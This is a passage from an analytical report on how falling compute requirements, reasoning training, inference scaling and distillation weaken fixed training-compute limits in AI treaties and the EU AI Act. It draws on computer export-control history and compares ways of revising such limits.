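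The first version of the paper estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2.23 a year at 10²³ FLOP. The revised version uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimates a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023, or 3,360 in total. These estimates exclude post-training and most improvements in data.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) later used results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The competition began in 2024, starting from a copy of a 2019 model. Gundlach estimates that, with the model's size and data held fixed, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. A rough allowance for better data raises this to about 2.2.

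The newest estimate comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by an average factor of 1.57 a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's limit.

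| Study | What it covers | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, existing models | 6 times (1–50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 times |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10 times (2–50) |
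| Gundlach | Small models, fixed size and data | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and text together | 1.57 times |

The low figures all come from experiments, and the high ones come from studies of existing models. The experiments are better controlled, but they cover tiny models and leave out reinforcement learning (training with rewards), which has driven many of the recent gains. The studies of existing models include training runs close to the size a treaty would limit, but their compute figures are often guesses, and developers may have trained newer models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure progress. For a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP, the most reasonable assumption is that the compute needed falls severalfold each year. A 60-fold annual fall seems too high to treat as the expected case, but drafters could not safely rule it out.

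Even the lowest estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls would matter in a treaty meant to last as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it falls by a factor of 1.6 each year, a fixed limit allows about ten times as much effective compute after five years and 12,000 times as much after twenty.

### Better designs

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, almost six years before DeepSeek-V3 came out. If the compute requirement fell tenfold every year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different. The causes of the decline matter for a treaty because a cap on the size of training runs affects each of them differently.

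The most obvious possible cause is architecture, the way a network's units are arranged and connected. Until about 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, which replaced them, can relate any word directly to the earlier ones.

Developers have since made many smaller changes, such as better ways of adjusting the weights or representing the order of words. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of these cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. The savings also overlap. On small models, the separate savings from the changes the team tested, including the move to Transformers, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold.

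Once researchers publish a better architecture, anyone can use it in a training run below the limit, so a cap on training runs does nothing to undo this kind of progress. The progress may also be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that long periods of small refinements alternate with rare, large changes. An average threefold improvement in efficiency per year could then include several years of little change followed by a sudden jump, and a limit that looked safe at one annual review could be badly out of date by the next.

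### Methods that pay off at scale

Switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a larger factor for larger models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

The other improvement of this kind was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Developers who followed an influential 2020 study made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The 2022 Chinchilla research, named after a model, showed that they should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. At the 2023 scale, this correction reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

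Together, the two changes produce a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the other improvements contribute only a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the total. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, the first version put their share at 91 percent at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a scale about 15 times larger.

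Much of the apparent algorithmic progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would also stop these gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers might also overlook new methods whose benefits only appear in runs larger than the treaty allows.

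Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this argument to MIRI's draft. Using the earlier version's figures, it compares a 21,400-fold gain when compute grows with a 155-fold gain when every run is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It calculates that the compute needed halves about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain over a longer period, so the compute needed falls 1.58-fold a year and halves about every 18 months. On either estimate, a hard cap on the size of runs would stay effective for longer than a threefold annual fall would suggest. Forethought adds that this weakens the case for banning research on algorithms.

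The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold advantage is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The measured rate also depends on which old method is the baseline. For one sequence of modern models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and no gain compared with ordinary Transformers. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by methods that need scale.

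MIRI's cap is also a million times higher than the 10¹⁸ FLOP in Forethought's comparison. At 10²⁴ FLOP, developers already benefit greatly from Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Some methods they discover in today's much larger runs, before any treaty exists, may also work at that scale. The argument is a reason to expect drift to slow once runs stop growing, but not a reason to expect it to stop.

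### Better data

Developers once trained models on fairly raw text from the internet. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to write questions and answers. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that these changes explain most of the progress researchers have attributed to algorithms. Developers' spending fits this argument. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated workplaces and websites where models practise tasks.

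Patel and Han tested the idea directly. They found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better text of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with 2019, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two reduced it by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 that multiplying them would give. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less, because its main contribution was to make very large runs possible.

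Gundlach is less convinced that the text itself improved so much. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same small collection about ten times, and fresh text of similar quality would also have saved a lot of compute. He suspects that better quality alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 over that period. Some newer collections may also resemble the benchmark questions more closely. If so, part of the measured progress is only improvement at taking tests, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities is falling more slowly than the scores suggest.

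Data improvements would be a problem for a treaty that caps scale, because developers can test whether one collection of text beats another by training many small models, all below the limit. A cap would also keep models small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have less room for useless material. They also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated AI researchers could be good at testing data by trial and error, which might speed up the process considerably.

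However, selection can only improve so far because it draws on a limited supply of text. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are subsets of the same public archive of web pages. Text written by models might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test this, and a treaty would also affect how capable those models could be.

### Is there a floor?

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling because developers keep learning better ways to train models. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2020. Nobody has found a lower limit to the compute required. By contrast, the critical mass of uranium-235 under given conditions is a property of the material, so it does not change as knowledge improves.

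Training a model always takes some computation, so the compute needed for a given capability must have a minimum. That minimum could be just below today's requirement or many orders of magnitude lower. The formulas that predict how models improve include an irreducible error, because most texts could continue in several ways and no model can always guess which one the writer chose. This error limits how accurate a model can become, but it does not determine the least compute needed to reach a given accuracy.

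The best evidence that the compute needed for a capability cannot fall below some level would be a proof. Mathematicians have shown that every position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and that some positions need all 20, so no future discovery can lower that number. A comparable proof for AI would require an exact definition of a capability, such as planning a cyberattack, and an argument that covers every possible training method, including those not yet invented. No such proof exists for any capability that a treaty might prohibit.

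A long plateau would be weaker evidence, for example if many skilled people with good reasons to succeed tried for ten years to reach a fixed capability with less compute and barely improved on the record. The case would be stronger if several unrelated designs, trained on different data, had all stalled at about the same amount of compute, because a single design may stall due to limits that other designs don't share.

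The NanoGPT speedrun is a small version of such a test, because the target stays fixed and the organisers publish every record. Gundlach expects it to reach a limit eventually, but so far it shows no sign of one, and progress has recently sped up. He thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude first, certainly if the rules allowed larger changes of architecture. A plateau would apply only to one small model and one level of accuracy, so we could not infer from it how much compute a superintelligence needs.

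Even if the compute requirement appeared to level off, it could start falling again without warning. A researcher who had studied only LSTMs before 2017 might have concluded that the requirement was levelling off, shortly before Transformers lowered it further. Outsiders also see only published methods, so a company or government with a better one could already need less compute than the apparent minimum. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. If a treaty's drafters mistook a temporary plateau for the minimum and set the limit too high, they could lower it later, but developers would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

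## What else separates training compute from capability?

Better methods weaken a fixed compute limit each year. But even models trained at the same time with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability. Much depends on how the developer divided the compute between the stages of training, whether the model learned from a stronger one, how long it runs before it answers, and which tools it can use. A count of training FLOP only partly covers some of these factors and omits others.

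### Reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, yet OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had taken more compute than its predecessor. Had the trend continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

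The difference came from post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Reasoning models then appeared, which learn through rewards to work through long chains of steps before answering. In Epoch's rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost.

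A limit set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training runs, though, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch also expected the next generation to need more training compute, because developers were expanding post-training so fast that it would soon use about as much compute as pre-training. Training compute may therefore be most misleading as a measure of capability just after developers discover a new technique, while applying it still takes little compute.

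Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much reasoning training added to capability. OpenAI probably built its first reasoning model, o1, from GPT-4o, so Epoch asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA-diamond, this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Similar comparisons, including some between Claude models, gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the FLOP count.

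About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains came in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Programming is central to cyberattacks and automated AI research, two of the abilities that worry treaty drafters.

In 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training. If Epoch's central estimate is right, this one technique would have used up the whole buffer.

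Reasoning training also removes one way to check developers' compute figures. When a company keeps its training compute secret, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* does not apply this method to reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

### Longer running time

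Part of the gain from reasoning models comes from the extra computation they do when they answer. Epoch compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "extended thinking" mode, in which it produces 10 to 20 times as much text. The longer thinking contributed about as much to the gain as the reasoning training did. The two effects multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.2 (√10).

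Users can also run a model many times on the same problem and choose the best answer. None of this changes the weights or adds to training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the standard amount of inference compute can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

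This trade is attractive to anyone with only a few hard problems to solve. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3 takes about

2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP.

An extended answer that uses a thousand times as much compute takes 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model, so a user could request about 45 million of these answers before inference used as much compute as training. A company with hundreds of millions of customers might prefer to train a better model once than to use this much compute on every answer, but an attacker may need only a few answers.

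*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains from extra inference compute level off unless researchers find ways past each plateau. Running a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of that compute.

A legal limit on training plus inference compute would depend partly on how people use a model, which nobody knows when training begins. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code all leave inference out. Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because its inspectors have to check on states.

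### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than the teacher needed, because it learns from worked answers or detailed predictions instead of raw text alone.

Victor Sanh and colleagues at the company Hugging Face published an early example, DistilBERT, in 2019. It was 40 percent smaller than its teacher, Google's language model BERT, and ran 60 percent faster, but kept 97 percent of BERT's score on a set of language tests.

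In January 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples for smaller models. One of these was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. After training on the examples, a process called distillation, it solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47 percent. The distillation also took little compute. Two passes over the examples would reach 10²² FLOP only if the examples averaged about 32,000 tokens each.

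Epoch notes that DeepSeek also partly distilled DeepSeek-V3 from an early version of R1, which it had built on an older model. The usual estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 leaves out the compute used to produce that version of R1.

Distillation is better at spreading an ability than at creating one, because somebody must first train the teacher model. If a treaty prevented superintelligence, no developer would have a superintelligent teacher to copy. But the MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could use those models as teachers to train student models with less compute than the limit, and the students would be more capable than you would expect from their own training compute.

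### Tools around a model

A search engine, a calculator or a command line can make a model more capable without further training. According to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1, transformed the industry*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, more than three points higher than without them, an improvement of roughly a quarter.

A short-answer exam probably understates how much tools add to a model's capability. A model that can only write text can describe how to repair a program, while one with a command line can run the program, read the error message and try again. Ansari argues that such an agent's capability comes as much from the surrounding software as from the model. That software doesn't add to the model's training FLOP.

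### What the counting rules include

The European Commission counts compute from activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so fine-tuning by the developer counts, but a user's longer running time does not. Pistillo and Villalobos would go further:

| Route | EU guidelines | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Count it | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute (proposed for the US order) |
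| Distillation | Count the compute used to generate non-public training data, but not the teacher's own training | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Enlarging an existing model | Count the training behind the reused weights | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| Longer running time | Not counted | Take it into account |

Under the tenfold allowance for distillation, a student model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be treated as if it had used 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

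The EU leaves out the teacher's training, which creates an obvious gap, but counting all of it would be worse. A tiny model that had learned from a few thousand answers by a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. An allowance between the two is more sensible, but it would have to be estimated. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. Rival governments could argue about whether the right factor for a particular model was two or ten, and a chip that counts operations could not settle the dispute, because it does not record who wrote the training text.

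The EU also has to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. As a rough test, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if doing so takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. The Commission made the test relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

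The Commission expects a modification that uses one third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications are that large yet. But Epoch's estimates suggest that much smaller modifications can have a large effect. Reasoning training that adds less than 20 percent to a model's compute falls well below the one-third threshold, even if it improves the model as much as several times more pre-training would. Pistillo and Villalobos's threshold of 15 percent would cover more of these cases. They chose it because fine-tuning had raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. That evidence concerns ordinary fine-tuning, so 15 percent may also be too high for reasoning training.

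Heim and Koessler recommended the opposite approach, counting only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, that developers repeat it many times on the same model, and that the known scaling laws describe pre-training. The point about repetition still holds, but the argument about size is much weaker now that developers use far more compute for post-training.

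### The dispute over the proxy

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. She bases her case partly on methods that improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. At the time, Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, adds that thresholds could divert safety work from nearer-term harms.

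Heim and Koessler accept much of the premise. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

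Unlike Hooker, Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, while capability tests and risk assessments decide which safeguards a model needs. Other regulators work in a similar way. American environmental officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then carry out a full risk assessment. Heim and Koessler also think Hooker misrepresents existing laws, which mostly use compute to trigger reports and evaluations.

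The measured gaps support Hooker's claim that compute cannot rank leading models reliably, but it is still useful as a filter. Reasoning training and distillation each seem to have about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, and longer running time perhaps the same effect as a hundredfold increase on most tasks, though these effects partly overlap. The training compute of AI models varies much more than that, so a regulator can be fairly confident that an ordinary model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP does not match the best models, and can concentrate on the few that might.

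A filter can also tolerate mistakes. If it selects a harmless model, the developer has to write a report and run some tests, and under the EU's rules it can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can designate that model because of its capabilities. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a crude proxy does little harm when it only decides who must register, but that rules that keep a model off the market need a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

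A ban on training models above a compute limit has no second stage for testing them. A developer cannot show that a banned model would be harmless, because the test would require the forbidden training run. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone if developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary, but a training ban rules out those tests. A dangerous model below the limit may attract no further attention until somebody uses it.

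Heim and Koessler also recommend that stricter requirements should generally have higher thresholds and better proxies. The MIRI agreement does the reverse, setting the strictest possible requirement, a ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU requires risk assessments. MIRI's reason is that missing one superintelligence would be far worse than banning many harmless models. That is an argument for accepting unnecessary bans, but Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a filter does not support it.

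## What can drafters do about a limit that moves?

As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models below a fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But developers also use more compute for training every year, so more models cross the threshold, and the companies and officials who have to deal with those models want it raised.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe both pressures in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, one of the six expert studies that the Joint Research Centre released. They estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Suppose a regulator starts with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to keep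 covering the same capabilities. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it would have to raise the threshold to 9.1 × 10²⁶ over the same period to keep covering about the same number of models. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500.

Erben and colleagues count improvements in society's defences as a further reason to raise a threshold over time. A model that could break into most companies' networks today may be harmless in five years if those companies have fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

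Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. The EU's upper tier is meant for the most advanced models, so its threshold can rise as those models use more compute. A ban on dangerous models has to lower its limit if better methods make a dangerous ability possible with less compute, even if the lower limit also covers many harmless models.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

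*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross the legal thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Only two models had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and the paper forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

A relative threshold would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Projections for 2025 to 2028 put the median at only 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35.

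The relative count is so steady because of how Kumar and Manning calculated it. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold range of model sizes received roughly ten times as much compute as the range below it, so each range held about the same number of models. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run always covers one such range, while a fixed threshold covers another range every time the largest run grows tenfold.

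The forecast covers a different set of models from those that EU officials will have to supervise. It includes models that Chinese companies may never offer in Europe, and it leaves out existing models that other companies have modified. It also relies on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. Forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues made projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

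Even the median of 165 models would strain the EU's resources. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Each employee would have four or five models to evaluate, and testing each one could take weeks.

### Limits on computer exports

Western governments have faced a similar problem with computers. During the Cold War they restricted the sale of powerful machines to the Soviet bloc, because designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes take a lot of computation. By the 1990s they set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a machine's peak speed. At the start of that decade the United States and Japan classed any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer.

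In 1995 President Clinton sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, American exporters needed a licence to sell any computer above these limits:

| Announced | Civilian buyers, MTOPS | Military buyers, MTOPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
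| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Over that time, a computer of 7,000 MTOPS remained just as useful for simulating a nuclear explosion. Officials raised the limits largely because ordinary commercial machines had reached them and the officials no longer believed they could control the sales. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop as the first personal computer the US government had classified as a weapon.

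In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, criticised officials for basing the 1995 change on a Stanford University study that did not assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. Congress had by then slowed the process by requiring the president to report each increase and wait 180 days. If computer performance doubles every 16 months, it rises by about 30 percent in 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

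In December 2000 the GAO went further and called the whole system ineffective. The rules measured one machine at a time, so a buyer could link many permitted machines into a cluster that exceeded the limit. Changing the limit would not have solved this, because the rules would still have applied to each machine separately.

The United States changed the measure in April 2006, in line with an agreement among the exporting countries that coordinate such controls. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point arithmetic. It weights vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, at 0.9 and ordinary processors at 0.3. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), so a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops without a licence. The new measure matched the officials'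 concern better, but computers kept getting faster, and by 2014 the limit was 8.0 weighted teraflops.

This history is discouraging for a treaty whose limit must fall. Companies that wanted higher limits could point to lost sales, but nobody could easily show how much each increase had weakened security.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The American controls on AI chips show a different weakness. In October 2022 the US government required a licence to sell China any chip with a processing performance of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule calculated processing performance by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, at 4,992 and 600. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and the faster H100 that kept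 their processing performance but had connections of 400 gigabytes per second.

These chips were legal and still very useful. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did many lower-scoring chips, depending on their performance per square millimetre. One of the new thresholds was 2,400, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. That is about 15 percent of the H100's score, but the H20 could read its memory faster, which matters a great deal for running a large model. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

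A company can legally design a product to fall just below a limit, and AI developers would do the same with a limit on training compute. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would plan training runs of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP and improve their models in ways that don't count towards it, such as using better data or running the trained model for longer. The limit would therefore encourage research into getting more capability from the same training compute, which would make the limit obsolete.

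### Revising the number

Drafters can schedule regular revisions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU review its threshold twice a year, checking how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. They recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they think the lower figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. At its current rate of growth, training compute would about double between reviews, so each new threshold would have to allow for that increase.

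Frequent revision makes planning harder for developers. A large training run takes two to six months, so a developer could begin under one rule and finish under another. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish projected ranges for the limit in advance. They also lean towards a permanent expert body that can act at any time, partly because fixed revision dates let companies time their training runs and announcements to their advantage.

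The European Commission can already change the threshold by a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision. The Commission does not appear to have used this power by December 2026, and the Act as amended in July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, so a simple procedure does not guarantee a timely change even when governments ask for one.

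A ban between rivals needs more agreement than that. The two draft treaties against superintelligence divide the decisions as follows:

| Decision | MIRI agreement | Book's treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency change to a limit | Director-general, for 30 days | Director-general, for 30 days |
| Keeping that change afterwards | The United States and China must both agree | Majority of the council, if consensus fails within 24 hours |
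| Exempting an activity from the ban | Technical body, subject to a veto by either country | Two-thirds of the council |

Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the director-general could lower the limit immediately after a breakthrough in training methods. But if either the United States or China objected, the old limit would return after 30 days, even though the breakthrough had made it more dangerous. The majority rule in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty avoids this veto, but a great power may refuse to join a treaty that lets other countries outvote it on security. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted changes to its schedules without new ratifications, though an objection from Russia delayed the first change.

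Drafters could instead write the reductions into the treaty, so that the limit falls unless the parties agree to stop it. A party with a veto could then use it to keep the reductions going, but not to block them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dated cuts in the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and let its members tighten the cuts later. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP fell threefold each year, it would reach 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and 1.2 × 10²² after four.

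A fixed schedule is weak because someone has to choose its rate in advance. A threefold reduction would be too slow if methods improved tenfold a year, and would ban harmless work if they barely improved. Inspectors could adjust the rate by measuring each year how much compute the best known methods need to reach a fixed test score. Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could set aside dedicated resources for them. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors could gather some evidence more cheaply by examining the code, data and results of every permitted run above 10²² FLOP. They would still miss any method that a government kept secret, and a government that wanted a high limit could dispute the measurements.

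### Limits tied to the largest run

A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far needs no revision. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of it is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When somebody trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and models trained with less are no longer covered. A regulator with a small staff can then concentrate on the leading developers.

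Erben and colleagues see several drawbacks. Developers cannot know the threshold in advance, because it depends on what their competitors do. Companies also gain a reason to exaggerate or conceal the size of their largest runs. Since the threshold follows spending, it does not reflect better methods.

These problems are tolerable in a transparency law, but a relative limit does not work for a ban. If a treaty prohibited all training runs above a tenth of the largest one to date, nobody could lawfully set a new record, so the limit would stay fixed. If states did allow new records, the limit would rise when it ought to fall.

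### Testing more models, or exempting some

Regulators can make an outdated threshold less harmful by attaching milder consequences to it. If crossing it only leads to a capability test, they can set it low, which makes an efficient model more likely to be tested. A lower threshold also means more tests. The MIRI agreement uses this method between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the technical body can request copies of an unfinished model and pause the training if it finds worrying abilities. This gives inspectors some protection against methods that improve faster than expected, provided they notice those abilities in time.

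Drafters can also set the ban itself far below the level they fear and exempt valuable work. Each tenfold cut in the limit gains them between about seven months and two years, depending on how fast methods improve. The lower limit would also prevent anyone from training some useful models.

Exemptions reduce the burden of a limit, but someone has to judge which systems qualify. Both treaty drafts name self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. A system that recognises pedestrians is easy to approve, but a medical model that reads research papers, plans experiments and writes software is much closer to a general-purpose model, and its developer would have a strong incentive to describe it as medical. Exempting such models would turn a definition based on compute into one based on purpose, with the difficulties that brings. The MIRI agreement also allows an exemption only if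 neither the United States nor China objects, so either could hold up the other's hospital project to win a concession on another issue.

### Restricting research on training methods

All these remedies respond to better methods after those methods appear. A treaty could instead try to stop people from developing them. Researchers at MIRI acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here for three reasons. Steady progress would make smaller and smaller groups of chips dangerous. A sudden advance could make the limit too lax without warning; one study estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. And someone might replace deep learning, today's approach based on large neural networks, with an approach that needs far less compute.

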